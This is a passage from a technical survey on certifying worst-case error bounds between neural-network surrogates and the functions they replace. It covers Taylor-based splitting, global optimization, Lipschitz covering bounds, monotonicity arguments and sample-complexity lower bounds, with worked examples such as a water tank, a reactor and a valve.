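on the domain [0.1, 10]. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 64 units for this function and set the tolerance at 0.007.

On the box [0.85, 1.15], the tangent to f at the center, c = 1, is T(x) = 1 − x/2. Since f is convex, the remainder f(x) − T(x) is never negative. It equals (√x − √c)²/(2√c), which on this box is largest at x = 0.85, where it is just under 0.0031. The first question is then whether N(x) ever falls to 0.9961 − x/2 or below, and the second is whether it ever rises to 1.007 − x/2 or above. If Marabou shows that neither happens, N stays between two parallel lines with a vertical gap of 0.0109 and is therefore within 0.007 of f everywhere on the box.

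A remainder of 0.003 uses up part of the tolerance. If the network's true error on a box is below 0.004, both answers must be "no". If the error is closer to 0.007, the proof may need smaller boxes.

The remainder must stay below 0.003, which limits the size of each box. The second derivative of f is 1/(4x^(3/2)), so on a box of radius δ around c the remainder reaches about δ²/(8c^(3/2)). Setting this equal to 0.003 and solving for δ gives a maximum radius of about 0.03 near x = 0.1 and about 0.9 near x = 10. Boxes can be larger at the right end of the domain because the curve is almost straight there, while it bends sharply at the left end.

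Adaptive splitting takes advantage of this. If the program halves only the boxes whose remainder is above 0.003, it ends up with 23 boxes. If all the boxes were the same size, they would have to be small enough for the left end, and the program would need 157.

The linear approximation reduces the number of boxes even more. Mathiesen and colleagues mention a cruder fallback, which uses the Lipschitz constant of f to enclose it between two constants on each box. Since f falls by 2.85 over the domain and can vary by only 0.003 within a box, the proof would need about 950 boxes with this fallback, even with adaptive splitting.

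### How long the proofs take

The table gives the times Mathiesen and colleagues report for networks with three layers of 64 units, with a limit of one hour for dReal. Their method certified the whole domain in every case.

| System | Inputs | Taylor method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Exponential system | 2 | 3.9 s | more than 1 hour |
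| Jet engine | 2 | 19 s | more than 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 49 s | more than 1 hour |
| Coupled sines | 2 | 69 s | more than 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69 s | more than 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 95 s | more than 1 hour |

On the water tank, the Taylor method is about 820 times as fast as dReal. With a 12-unit network and a tolerance of 0.097, however, both methods took 0.02 seconds. When the network grew to 192 units and the tolerance shrank to 0.007, dReal slowed down by a factor of more than 20,000 and the Taylor method by a factor of 28. Because network size and tolerance changed together, these figures don't show which slowed dReal more.

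Settling each box separately also lets the program list the boxes on which the bound holds, even if the bound fails on others. In that case, dReal returns a single counterexample and no information about the rest of the domain.

### When the reference is itself a network

The reference function can also be a larger network, which is itself a very long formula. In their compression test, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five layers of 1,024 units on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model known for its chaotic behavior. They then trained a smaller network, with five layers of 128 units, to copy the first network's outputs without using the original data.

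Here, CROWN's linear upper and lower bounds on the large network replace T + R_max and T + R_min in the two questions. The Taylor remainder can't be used because the derivative of a ReLU network jumps at its creases. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

The proof succeeded with ε = 0.6 on a domain 60 units wide in each of its three inputs. The program examined 3,504,327 boxes in 89 hours and 13 minutes, or about 11 per second. This running time is practical for someone who will compress a network once and use it for years, but much less so for a designer who wants to try many candidates.

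Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, instead construct the surrogate and its error bound together. Their reference functions are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which each unit applies a learned curve. They replace each curve with connected straight segments and calculate the largest gap between the two. The surrogate's total error is at most a weighted sum of these gaps.

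The weights show where extra segments help most. Suppose that a network computes 3a(x) + 0.1b(x), where a and b are curves. If the segments miss a by at most e₁ and b by at most e₂, the total error is at most 3e₁ + 0.1e₂, so most of the segments should go to a. Schwartz and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a fixed limit. They tested the method on KANs with 20 to 22,000 parameters, adding the proved error to the output range computed for the stand-in. The resulting ranges were consistently narrower than when every unit had the same number of segments. A ReLU network can represent any chain of straight segments exactly, so existing verifiers could in principle be applied to the stand-in.

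### Searching for the largest error

One can also search for the worst-case error directly, by maximizing |f(x) − N(x)| over the domain, instead of testing one value of ε after another. Gradient methods aren't enough for a proof because they may stop at a local maximum and miss a larger error elsewhere. A global optimization solver tracks both the largest error it has found at an actual input and an upper limit on the error over the whole domain. It keeps splitting the domain until these two values are nearly equal, and the upper limit is valid even if the solver stops early.

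To compute the upper limit, the solver needs simple bounds on the nonlinear parts of f. Products are a common case, and the usual tool for them is the McCormick relaxation. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ mx + ly − lm

The right-hand side is linear, and the other limits on x and y give three similar inequalities. If both variables lie between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow any product from 0 to 1/2 at x = y = 1/2, although the true product is 1/4. Halving both ranges cuts the largest gap to a quarter of its size.

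Haddad and colleagues used global optimization, with the commercial solver Gurobi, to find the largest error of each of two networks in a chemical reactor model. The networks replace the products of concentrations and residence time that determine how much of each substance reacts. A designer uses the networks to find the shortest residence time that still gives the required yield.

Their main point is that the domain should exclude combinations of concentrations that can't occur in the reactor. A box of concentrations includes many of these because it ignores the mass balance, which ties the concentrations together. Adding the mass balance and the required yield to the maximization excludes them, which gives a smaller worst-case error. But these constraints depend on the reaction terms, and the solver could use either the true terms or the network's predictions. With the predictions alone,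 a bad network might rule out most or all of the real operating region and so appear accurate. Haddad and colleagues therefore solve the problem once with the true terms and once with the predicted ones, and take the larger error.

The bounds with constraints were tighter than the bound over the full box and agreed better with how the surrogates performed in use. A surrogate with 45 units had a considerable worst-case error over the box, but it led to a residence time only 4.3% from the true optimum. With 180 units, the difference was 0.05%.

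The solver's workload depends on how it represents the network. The mixed-integer encoding gives every unit its own variables. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) instead carries McCormick relaxations through the network from input to output, so the solver only has to split the ranges of the original inputs. On problems including a fermentation process and a compressor plant, the paper's solver, MAiNGO, compared favorably with the general-purpose global solver BARON. *Deterministic Global Process Optimization* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to flash calculations, which predict how a mixture separates into vapor and liquid. *Guaranteed Accuracy of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Models Using Bilevel Optimization* (Doncevic, Mitsos and colleagues, 2021) cites that work as showing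 that MAiNGO can efficiently compute a guaranteed worst-case error between a network and the original model.

Doncevic and colleagues use the result for training, much as Abate and colleagues use dReal. MAiNGO finds the input with the largest error, and training then lowers the largest error over the inputs collected so far. They argue that ordinary training treats a few large errors as outliers and leaves them in place to get a lower average. That makes sense for noisy measurements, but not for simulation data, where any large error comes from the surrogate. If the surrogate is simple enough for its training problem to be convex, the method is guaranteed to find the version with the smallest possible worst-case error. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the evidence that the method works for neural networks is only experimental.

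The difficulty of bounding the error depends heavily on the form of f, as power grids show. Under a linear simplification of the grid equations, the correct answer and the network can be encoded in the same mixed-integer linear program. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* bounds the distance between predicted and optimal decisions this way. The full equations for alternating current contain products of voltages, so they are not linear. One group searched for a worst-case violation on a grid with 39 nodes and still had no exact answer after five hours.

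In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) compute an upper bound on the maximum error rather than its exact value. They replace each product of two variables with a new variable, which gives a convex problem that a solver can handle. The first bound is very loose because the new variables can take values that no actual product could have. To tighten it, they multiply pairs of known inequalities, as in the McCormick relaxation, and add the resulting constraints in stages. On grids with 14 to 200 nodes, the resulting bounds were often orders of magnitude tighter than Gurobi's.

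### Bounding the difference directly

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis gave two reasons for not using the tools from the verification competition: the tools could not be applied directly to the power-flow equations, and many were designed for small changes around one input rather than for a whole domain. The first reason is now much weaker. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN bounds any function built from supported operations, which now include products, division, square roots, exponentials and sines. A user can therefore write f − N as one function and bound it directly with the program.

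This gives a tighter bound than treating f and N separately, as it did for the linear reference function x/2 earlier. In the water tank example, if the network equals 1 − x/2 on [0.85, 1.15], separate ranges for f and N give an error bound of 0.15. For the combined function, the program can enclose √x between a chord and a tangent, whose slopes nearly cancel the slope of the network. The resulting bound is 0.0031, almost exactly the true maximum error.

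α,β-CROWN begins to split only if a gradient-based search finds no counterexample and a single bound for the whole domain is too loose. A common rule for choosing where to cut uses the linear bound that the program has just computed. For each input, it multiplies the size of the coefficient by the width of the box, and it cuts along the input with the largest product. Li and colleagues, who include one of the tool's developers, state that it scales much better than dReal on problems that both can handle. They also describe how to use it as a global optimizer, with the proved bounds showing how far the best input found might be from the true optimum.

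*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) combines the two approaches. It keeps the Taylor expansion with a proved remainder for the equations of motion, but replaces Marabou with bound propagation for the network. It aims to prove that a controlled system stays within a safe region, which leads to the same kind of inequality as an error bound.

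### Why the number of inputs matters

All the methods above rely on splitting the input domain, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The Taylor remainder shrinks with the square of the box's width, so halving every side of every box divides the remainder by four but multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. The triangle meshes that Abate and colleagues used for comparison follow this pattern. For the jet engine, with two inputs, cutting the error bound from 1.33 to 0.33 took four times as many pieces. For the steam governor, with three inputs, a similar cut from 3.58 to 0.89 took eight times as many. For a function with 31 inputs, like the TGLF surrogate, halving every side of a single box once would give more than two billion boxes.

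The network's on/off patterns also add difficulty, even when there are few inputs. Better splitting rules shorten typical running times but not the worst case. *Learning to Split* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses how Marabou splits. With this policy, Marabou solved more problems in less time than with its built-in rules, especially among the harder problems.

The growth with the number of inputs is also a worst case, and many formulas avoid it. The jet-engine model has two equations, where a dot marks a rate of change:

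ẋ = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1

ẏ = 3x − y

The second equation is linear, so its remainder is zero, and a single box may be enough. The first is nonlinear only in x, so cuts along y don't reduce its remainder. Mathiesen and colleagues benefit from this because they check each output separately and choose each cut by its effect on the remainder. Suppose one output is nonlinear only in x, the other only in y, and each needs ten intervals. Checking them separately takes 20 boxes, while checking them on a common grid takes 100. Checking outputs separately works for the L∞ norm but not for the Euclidean norm.

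The spacecraft model has a similar structure. Two of its five equations are linear, and a third involves only two of the seven inputs. The other two equations, for the velocities, involve five or six inputs each, but none of the equations depends on the position angle. The compression test had only three inputs, yet it took more than 3,000 times as long. Its reference was a ReLU network whose outputs can depend nonlinearly on every input, so it had no such structure to exploit. CROWN's bounds are also loose on a deep network, which probably added to the time.

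## What can be proved when the reference can only be sampled?

Some reference functions are programs that a user can run but not analyze. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating hypersonic reentry simulations using deep learning-based hybridization (with guarantees)*, replaced one such program, a solver for the chemical reactions that took most of the computing time in a reentry simulation. As with any function known only through samples, a proof also needs a limit on how fast f can change. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L_f such that

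|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L_f ‖x − y‖

for all x and y in the domain. A ReLU network also has a Lipschitz constant, L_N.

Suppose that every point of the domain lies within a distance r of some sample. Take any x and let xᵢ be the nearest sample. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − N(xᵢ)| + |N(xᵢ) − N(x)|

Between x and xᵢ, f changes by at most L_f r and N by at most L_N r. The middle term is the error at a sample, which we can measure. Therefore

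worst-case error ≤ largest sampled error + (L_f + L_N) r

This is the covering bound, so called because balls of radius r around the samples cover the domain.

The term (L_f + L_N) r allows for the gaps between samples, and keeping it small can require a huge number of samples. Suppose the domain is the unit cube, L_f + L_N = 4, and the allowance is 0.01, so that r = 0.0025. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, we can divide the cube into cells of width 0.005 and put a sample at the center of each. That takes 200 samples per axis, which is 40,000 samples for two inputs and 6.4 × 10¹³ for six, or about two million years of computation at one second per run.

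The constants and r must use the same measure of distance. Many methods for computing L_N use straight-line distance, which puts the corner of a six-dimensional cell √6 times as far from its center. With the same constants, the grid would then need 490 samples per axis, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ in all.

With six inputs, halving L_f + L_N divides the number of samples needed by 64, so L_N is worth computing carefully.

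### The network's Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but the covering bound only needs an upper limit. The simplest valid L_N is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, because each matrix stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, adding a bias leaves the distance unchanged, and ReLU never increases it.

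In the earlier example N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the hidden layer copies x twice, so its weight matrix has spectral norm √2. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so its spectral norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, although the steepest slope of N is 1.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimating a deep network's Lipschitz constant by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. It also gives the example ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)), for which the product is a million even though the output is always zero.

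Part of the gap comes only from how the weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function, but the spectral norms change. Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling that minimizes the product of these norms. On a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A more elaborate method, ECLipsE, reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

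ECLipsE builds on LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by s, its output changes by some d between 0 and s, so d(s − d) ≥ 0. In the example, both units receive the same x. A change of s in x changes their outputs by d₁ and d₂, and changes N by d₁ − d₂. Multiplying out confirms that

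s² − (d₁ − d₂)² = (d₁ + d₂ − s)² + 2d₁(s − d₁) + 2d₂(s − d₂)

No term on the right can be negative, so |d₁ − d₂| ≤ |s|. This proves that L_N = 1 is valid, and 1 is the exact constant.

The multipliers are both 2 in this example, but for a larger network a computer has to find them by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a certain matrix must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the general form. LipSDP originally allowed extra multipliers that link different units, but researchers have since found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using only one multiplier per unit, as in the example.

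LipSDP ignores the biases, which can make its bound loose. If the second unit of the example were also ReLU(x), N would be zero everywhere, but the weights would be the same, so LipSDP would still give a Lipschitz bound of 1.

LipSDP becomes slow for deep networks because its matrix grows with every layer. ECLipsE instead solves one small problem per layer, so its running time grows in proportion to the depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

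The covering bound compares each x only with a nearby sample, so a constant that holds within a distance r of that sample is enough. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compute such constants in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* by finding the range of each unit's input over a small ball. A unit that cannot switch within the ball has a fixed slope, which tightens the bound. In the example, both units are on within 0.1 of x = 1.5, so their changes cancel and the local constant is 0.

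A local bound can be much smaller than the product of norms. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The slope at the center of the ball was 0.0015, and no valid constant can be smaller than that. The tightest version of the local bound dropped sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25, and it came close to 0.0015 for still smaller balls. On large regions the local constant is close to the global one, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods there, which need less computation. Local constants also require a separate calculation around every sample, so the two-input example would need 40,000 calculations.

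We can also do without the network's Lipschitz constant L_N, because a verifier can bound the range of N on each cell directly. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the tightest box around a network's outputs gives a sharper estimate than a Lipschitz constant does.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues offer both kinds of analysis in *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification*. One method uses Lipschitz constants, and the other uses reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every output for a given set of inputs. Their examples are a robotic arm and compressing a network.

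In network compression, the reference is also a neural network, so reachability analysis can cover both functions. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) merge the large and small networks into one that outputs their difference, then bound that output. They use this bound to speed up the verification of ACAS Xu, since a property proved for the small network with enough margin also holds for the large one.

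### The reference function's Lipschitz constant

L_f has to come from knowledge of f. When f is a network, a program can compute L_f. *ReachNN* (2019) does this to bound the error of a polynomial that replaces a neural-network controller. For a physical system, there may be a known limit on how strongly the output can respond to each input.

Samples can't supply the constant. For any two of them, the definition gives

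|f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ L_f

so the steepest slope between exact samples is at most the true constant, and it falls short unless the samples happen to catch the steepest part of f. Nor can samples rule out a much larger constant. As *From Isotonic to Lipschitz Regression* (2023) points out, a function with a large enough constant can pass through any finite set of points.

Noise in the samples can push an estimate above the true Lipschitz constant, but this doesn't provide a guaranteed upper bound. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that such a bound can't be estimated unless every input has a sample. Keslin instead constructs a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability and proves that it converges to the true constant as the number of samples grows. However, a user can't tell from this convergence whether the estimate from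 a particular dataset is high enough. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes the same drawback in another standard estimator.

A common remedy is to multiply the steepest sampled slope by a safety factor, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) does for systems it treats as black boxes. This adds the assumption that the factor is large enough for f. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) includes a test function designed so that this kind of overestimate provably fails.

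The valve example shows what happens when the constant is wrong. This time, let the surrogate be the straight line N(x) = 20 + 5x, and let the true temperature have the spike. It equals 20 + 5x except between 0.502 and 0.508, where it rises to 3 degrees above the line and falls back. An engineer measures it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. All 101 measurements agree exactly with the surrogate, and the steepest slope between them is 5. To be safe, the engineer doubles this and takes L_f = 10. With L_N = 5 and r = 0.005, the covering bound is

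0 + (10 + 5) × 0.005 = 0.075 degrees

The true worst-case error is 3 degrees, 40 times as large. The only mistake in the calculation is the value of L_f, which should be 1,005. With that value, the bound is 5.05 degrees, which is valid but not very useful.

This kind of guarantee is therefore conditional, and stating the condition makes it more informative. Working backward from a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, the engineer finds that the bound holds if L_f is at most 95. The engineer may be able to rule out a steeper response on physical grounds without knowing L_f exactly.

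### Samples that do not form a grid

Simulation data rarely forms a regular grid, so finding r can be difficult. Novello, Gauchy and colleagues, in *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for scientific machine learning using Lipschitz neural networks*, divide the domain into Voronoi cells, each of which contains the points closer to one sample than to any other. If the farthest point of cell i is at a distance rᵢ from its sample, then

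worst-case error ≤ the largest value of |f(xᵢ) − N(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_N) rᵢ

This can be tighter than the covering bound because it no longer adds a large gap in one place to a large error in another. Novello and colleagues also use networks whose design limits L_N in advance, but this restriction raised the mean squared error by about half in their main test.

The bounds were close to the true error for functions of two inputs. With 10,000 samples of sin(x) sin(y), the bound was 0.098, and the largest error in a dense test was 0.087. For a more irregular function, the bound was 0.53 and the largest error was 0.42.

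In the main test, the network predicted the final temperature at a point on a square plate from six inputs: the point's two coordinates and four boundary temperatures between 0 and 1. The data came from 5,000 simulations, each on a grid of 32 by 32 points. The time needed to compute Voronoi cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the researchers could use only 20,000 of the 5.12 million data points. The calculation took more than 3,000 seconds and gave a bound of 84, while the largest error found by sampling was 0.17.

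They improved this in two ways. The first computes Voronoi cells only for the four boundary temperatures, which is enough because every simulation uses the same grid of positions. It took 1.7 seconds, used all the data and gave a bound of 1.63. The second puts a regular grid over all six inputs, finds a nearby sample for each grid point, and uses the actual change in N between the two points, which is often much smaller than L_N times the distance. It gave a bound of 1.20 after about eight minutes.

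Even a bound of 1.20 is too large to be useful. The final temperature on the plate always lies between the lowest and highest boundary temperatures, so it is between 0 and 1. A surrogate that always outputs 0.5 would therefore have a proved error of at most 0.5.

The bound also requires a value for L_f. Novello and colleagues suggest deriving it from the physics or estimating it from the slopes between neighboring samples, but an estimated constant does not give a strict upper bound. For the plate, L_f may not be finite, because the exact temperature jumps at any corner where the two sides are held at different temperatures.

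A later version of the work, *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for Lipschitz approximators, application to Scientific ML*, makes better use of the samples. At any input x, the value f(x) lies within L_f ‖x − xᵢ‖ of f(xᵢ), so

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ L_f ‖x − xᵢ‖ + |f(xᵢ) − N(x)|

for every sample i. The smallest right-hand side gives the best limit at that x. A global search then looks for the x at which this limit is largest, splitting the domain as it goes, and the user can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound. On a surrogate for aircraft braking distance, the search converged quickly to a bound not far above the largest error in the training data.

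### Checking only the errors that matter

When an optimizer minimizes a surrogate's predicted cost, the only harmful errors are those where the surrogate underestimates the true cost of a design the optimizer might choose. In *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers*, Bounja, Achchab and Sakat (2026) show how to bound only these errors from a finite set of samples.

Let F(x) be the true cost of a design x, S(x) the surrogate's prediction, and m the lowest value of S. Suppose the optimizer may return any design with S(x) ≤ m + ε, and the true cost is never below a known number ℓ. Any prediction below ℓ is then too low, so the method replaces it with ℓ. The goal is to bound δ, the largest amount by which F(x) exceeds the corrected prediction among the designs the optimizer may return.

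If every such design lies within r of a sample, then

δ ≤ largest excess at a sample + (L_F + L_S) r

where the excess counts as zero wherever F is below the corrected prediction. The proof is the same as for the covering bound. The chosen design then costs at most δ + max(0, m + ε − ℓ) more than the true optimum.

A limit on δ alone would not be enough. The surrogate could be exact at the design the optimizer selects but predict far too high a cost at the true optimum, so the optimizer would miss it. Comparing m with ℓ excludes this case, because when the predicted cost is close to the lowest possible value, no other design can be much better.

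Bounja and colleagues work through an example with one input, using simple parabolas for both functions:

F(x) = ½(x − 0.02)² and S(x) = 2x² − 1

Here m = −1, ℓ = 0 and ε = 1.3, so the optimizer may choose any x between about −0.806 and 0.806. With 1,001 evenly spaced samples, the allowance for gaps between samples is 0.003, and δ is below 0.27. The chosen design's objective value therefore exceeds the optimum by at most 0.27 + 0.3 = 0.57. The true worst-case excess is 0.34. An ordinary two-sided error bound could not be below 1, because the surrogate is too low by about 1 near x = 0, where its error does no harm. Bounja and colleagues lower the guarantee to 0.448 by using known limits on the curvature of both functions.

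The surrogate's error outside the region the optimizer may choose from does not affect the result, however large it is. Inside the region, the method still needs values of L_F and L_S, and the number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### What stronger assumptions buy

If the second derivative of f is also bounded, far fewer samples are enough. When f has one input, its second derivative is between −M and M, and the samples are h apart, a straight line between neighboring samples differs from f by at most Mh²/8. The connected lines form a known function, so a verifier can bound their distance from N. Adding Mh²/8 to that bound gives a bound on the worst-case error.

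With several inputs, we can interpolate along each axis in turn and add the allowances. If M applies along each of d axes, the total is dMh²/8. The table compares the number of samples needed on the unit cube for an allowance of 0.01, first with L_f + L_N = 4 and then with M = 4.

| Inputs | Lipschitz constants | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 9 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 121 |
| 3 | 8 million | 2,744 |
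| 6 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 47 million |

At one second per run, 47 million runs would take about a year and a half on one processor, or a few days on several hundred. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and samples can't establish M, just as they can't establish L_f.

Monotonicity is a different kind of assumption, and it needs no constant. Suppose that f never decreases when any of its inputs increases. On a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, we then have

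f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b)

so two samples limit f on the whole box. In the valve example, suppose the engineer knows that opening the valve further never lowers the temperature. The 3-degree spike is then impossible, because the temperature would have to fall again after the peak. Between 0.50 and 0.51, the true temperature must lie between the measured values of 22.5 and 22.55. The surrogate stays in the same range, so its error there is at most 0.05 degrees. The same argument works for every other interval, so the 101 measurements prove a bound of 0.05 degrees over the whole domain.

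Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, use monotonicity to train a surrogate that never gives too low an answer. They have in mind quantities such as braking distance, where an underestimate could be deadly. Their network has no negative weights, which makes it monotonic as well. They cover the domain with boxes and train the network until N(a) ≥ f(b) on every box. For any x in a box, it follows that

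N(x) ≥ N(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x)

A finite number of checks therefore proves that N is not below f anywhere in the domain, even if f has jumps. The guarantee doesn't limit how far N can be above f, but a second network trained to underestimate f would give a range that always contains the true value.

The method splits a box only if f differs too much between its two corners, so it uses few samples where f is nearly flat. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Gauffriau and colleagues restrict the method to functions with a moderate number of inputs.

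## How many samples would a guarantee need?

The sample counts in the previous section grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth if the user knows only that f is a ReLU network of a given size with weights below a given limit. This applies to someone copying a network that they can query but not inspect.

### The lower bound

Suppose that f has d inputs between 0 and 1 and L layers of at most 3d units, and that no weight or bias is larger than c in absolute value. If a method recovers every such network to within ε at every input from m samples, then

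m ≥ (c^L (3d)^(L−2) / (512 ε))^d

The exponent is the number of inputs, and the quantity in brackets grows exponentially with the number of layers. The bound counts only samples, and it holds even if they are exact and the method has unlimited computing time. It doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

For example, Berner and colleagues take a tolerance of 1/1024, 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2. Such a network has at most 11,116 weights and biases, but the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

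This example is less alarming than it looks, because networks in this class can have outputs as large as 1.7 × 10¹³. For an output that large, an error of 1/1024 is smaller than double-precision rounding error. The formula still requires about 10²⁵ samples at a tolerance of one million, but less than one at 50 million. Stricter weight limits also weaken the bound. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 1, and so do the squared biases, the bound for 15 inputs is uninformative unless the tolerance is below 1/11,520.

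### How a bump escapes the samples

The proof relies on narrow bumps, like the spike in the valve example. To build one around a point y, take for each input a function Λᵢ that equals 1 at yᵢ and falls in a straight line on both sides, reaching zero at a distance of 1/M. Then add these functions and cut off everything below d − 1:

bump(x) = ReLU(Λ₁(x₁) + … + Λ_d(x_d) − (d − 1))

No term exceeds 1, so the sum exceeds d − 1 only if every term is positive. The bump is therefore zero outside a small cube around y. If every weight in a further layer equals c, that layer adds up 3d equal values and multiplies the sum by c, which makes the bump 3dc times as high. This is why the bound grows so quickly with depth. The weight limits still restrict the slope, so a bump that is half as wide can be at most half as high.

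Suppose a method takes m samples. Divide the domain into at least 2m cells, each with room for one bump. Each sample can fall inside at most one bump, so at least half of the bumps are zero at every sample. Let h be the height of one of these bumps. The reference function could be this bump or the same bump upside down. All the samples would be zero in both cases, so the method must return the same surrogate. The two bumps differ by 2h at the peak, so the surrogate is wrong by at least h for one of them. A smaller h requires narrower bumps, and halving the width takes 2^d times as many samples.

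Choosing each sample based on earlier ones doesn't help. As long as every sampled value is zero, a deterministic method always samples the same points, so a bump can be placed where it takes no samples. A randomized method's sample points can't be predicted, but any particular set of them still misses at least half of the bumps. Averaging over all the bumps then shows that the expected error is large for at least one of them. Measuring derivatives of f doesn't help either, because a function that is zero all around a sample point has zero derivatives there.

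The same argument limits what one can prove about an existing surrogate. If N is zero everywhere and every sampled value of f is zero, f could still be one of the hidden bumps, so no valid error bound can be below h.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* gives a simpler proof that places a single bump at random. This works because most of a high-dimensional cube is far from every sample. With 15 inputs and a million samples, cubes of side 0.2 centered on the samples cover at most 10⁶ × 0.2¹⁵ of the domain, or about 0.003%.

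### A matching upper bound

For the same class of networks, Berner and colleagues describe a method that needs at most

(d c^L (3d)^(L−1) / ε)^d

samples. It samples f on a regular grid and uses the value at the center of each cell for the whole cell. The weight limits imply a Lipschitz constant for f, and the error bound then follows in the same way as the covering bound.

The upper and lower bounds depend on ε, c and L in the same way, so in the worst case no method improves on a plain grid by more than a factor that depends on d. This factor, the ratio of the two bounds, is about 1,500 for one input and 10⁸³ for 15. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is the best possible.

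An earlier paper, *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021), concerns functions that small networks approximate well. Suppose f has d inputs and, for every n, some network with n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of f. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the worst-case error guaranteed from m samples can't fall faster than m^(−1/d), however large α is. This means m samples are not generally enough to guarantee an error of about m^(−α). With ten inputs and α = 2, a network with 1,000 weights could be accurate to one part in a million, but halving the guaranteed error would take at least about 1,000 times as many samples. Polynomial approximation has no such gap, because it needs roughly as many samples as there are coefficients.

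This result describes only how the error falls as m grows, whereas the later bound of Berner and colleagues gives a sample count for a particular network. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* extends the earlier result to networks whose input is a whole function, such as the initial temperature along a rod. For these networks, the guaranteed worst-case error falls more slowly than any fixed power of 1/m.

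### Why a small average error is easier

A hidden bump has little effect on the average error. With 15 inputs and a million samples, each bump in the proof covers less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the domain. According to standard results in learning theory, the number of samples needed for a given mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the network. These results assume that training finds the network that fits the samples best, which may take impractically long.

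In *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026), Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan give a method that learns any function f with a known Lipschitz constant from normally distributed inputs. For a fixed mean error, both the running time and the number of samples grow polynomially with d. The function it returns has the same Lipschitz constant as f, which rules out steep spikes.

Even this does not give a useful worst-case bound when there are many inputs. Suppose that f and N both have Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit cube, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. With 15 inputs, they can differ by 0.1 at a corner while their mean difference is 2 × 10⁻²². To rule out an error of 0.1 from the mean alone, one would have to know that the mean difference was below 2 × 10⁻²².

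### What happened in training

Berner and colleagues also trained networks in the usual way to see how large the gap between mean and worst-case error is in practice. They used 40 random ReLU networks with five layers as reference functions and trained other networks on 100 to 100,000 random samples of each. They did this for one and for three inputs, varying the width, batch size and random seed, for a total of 8,640 training runs. They measured the errors at about 17 million random points.

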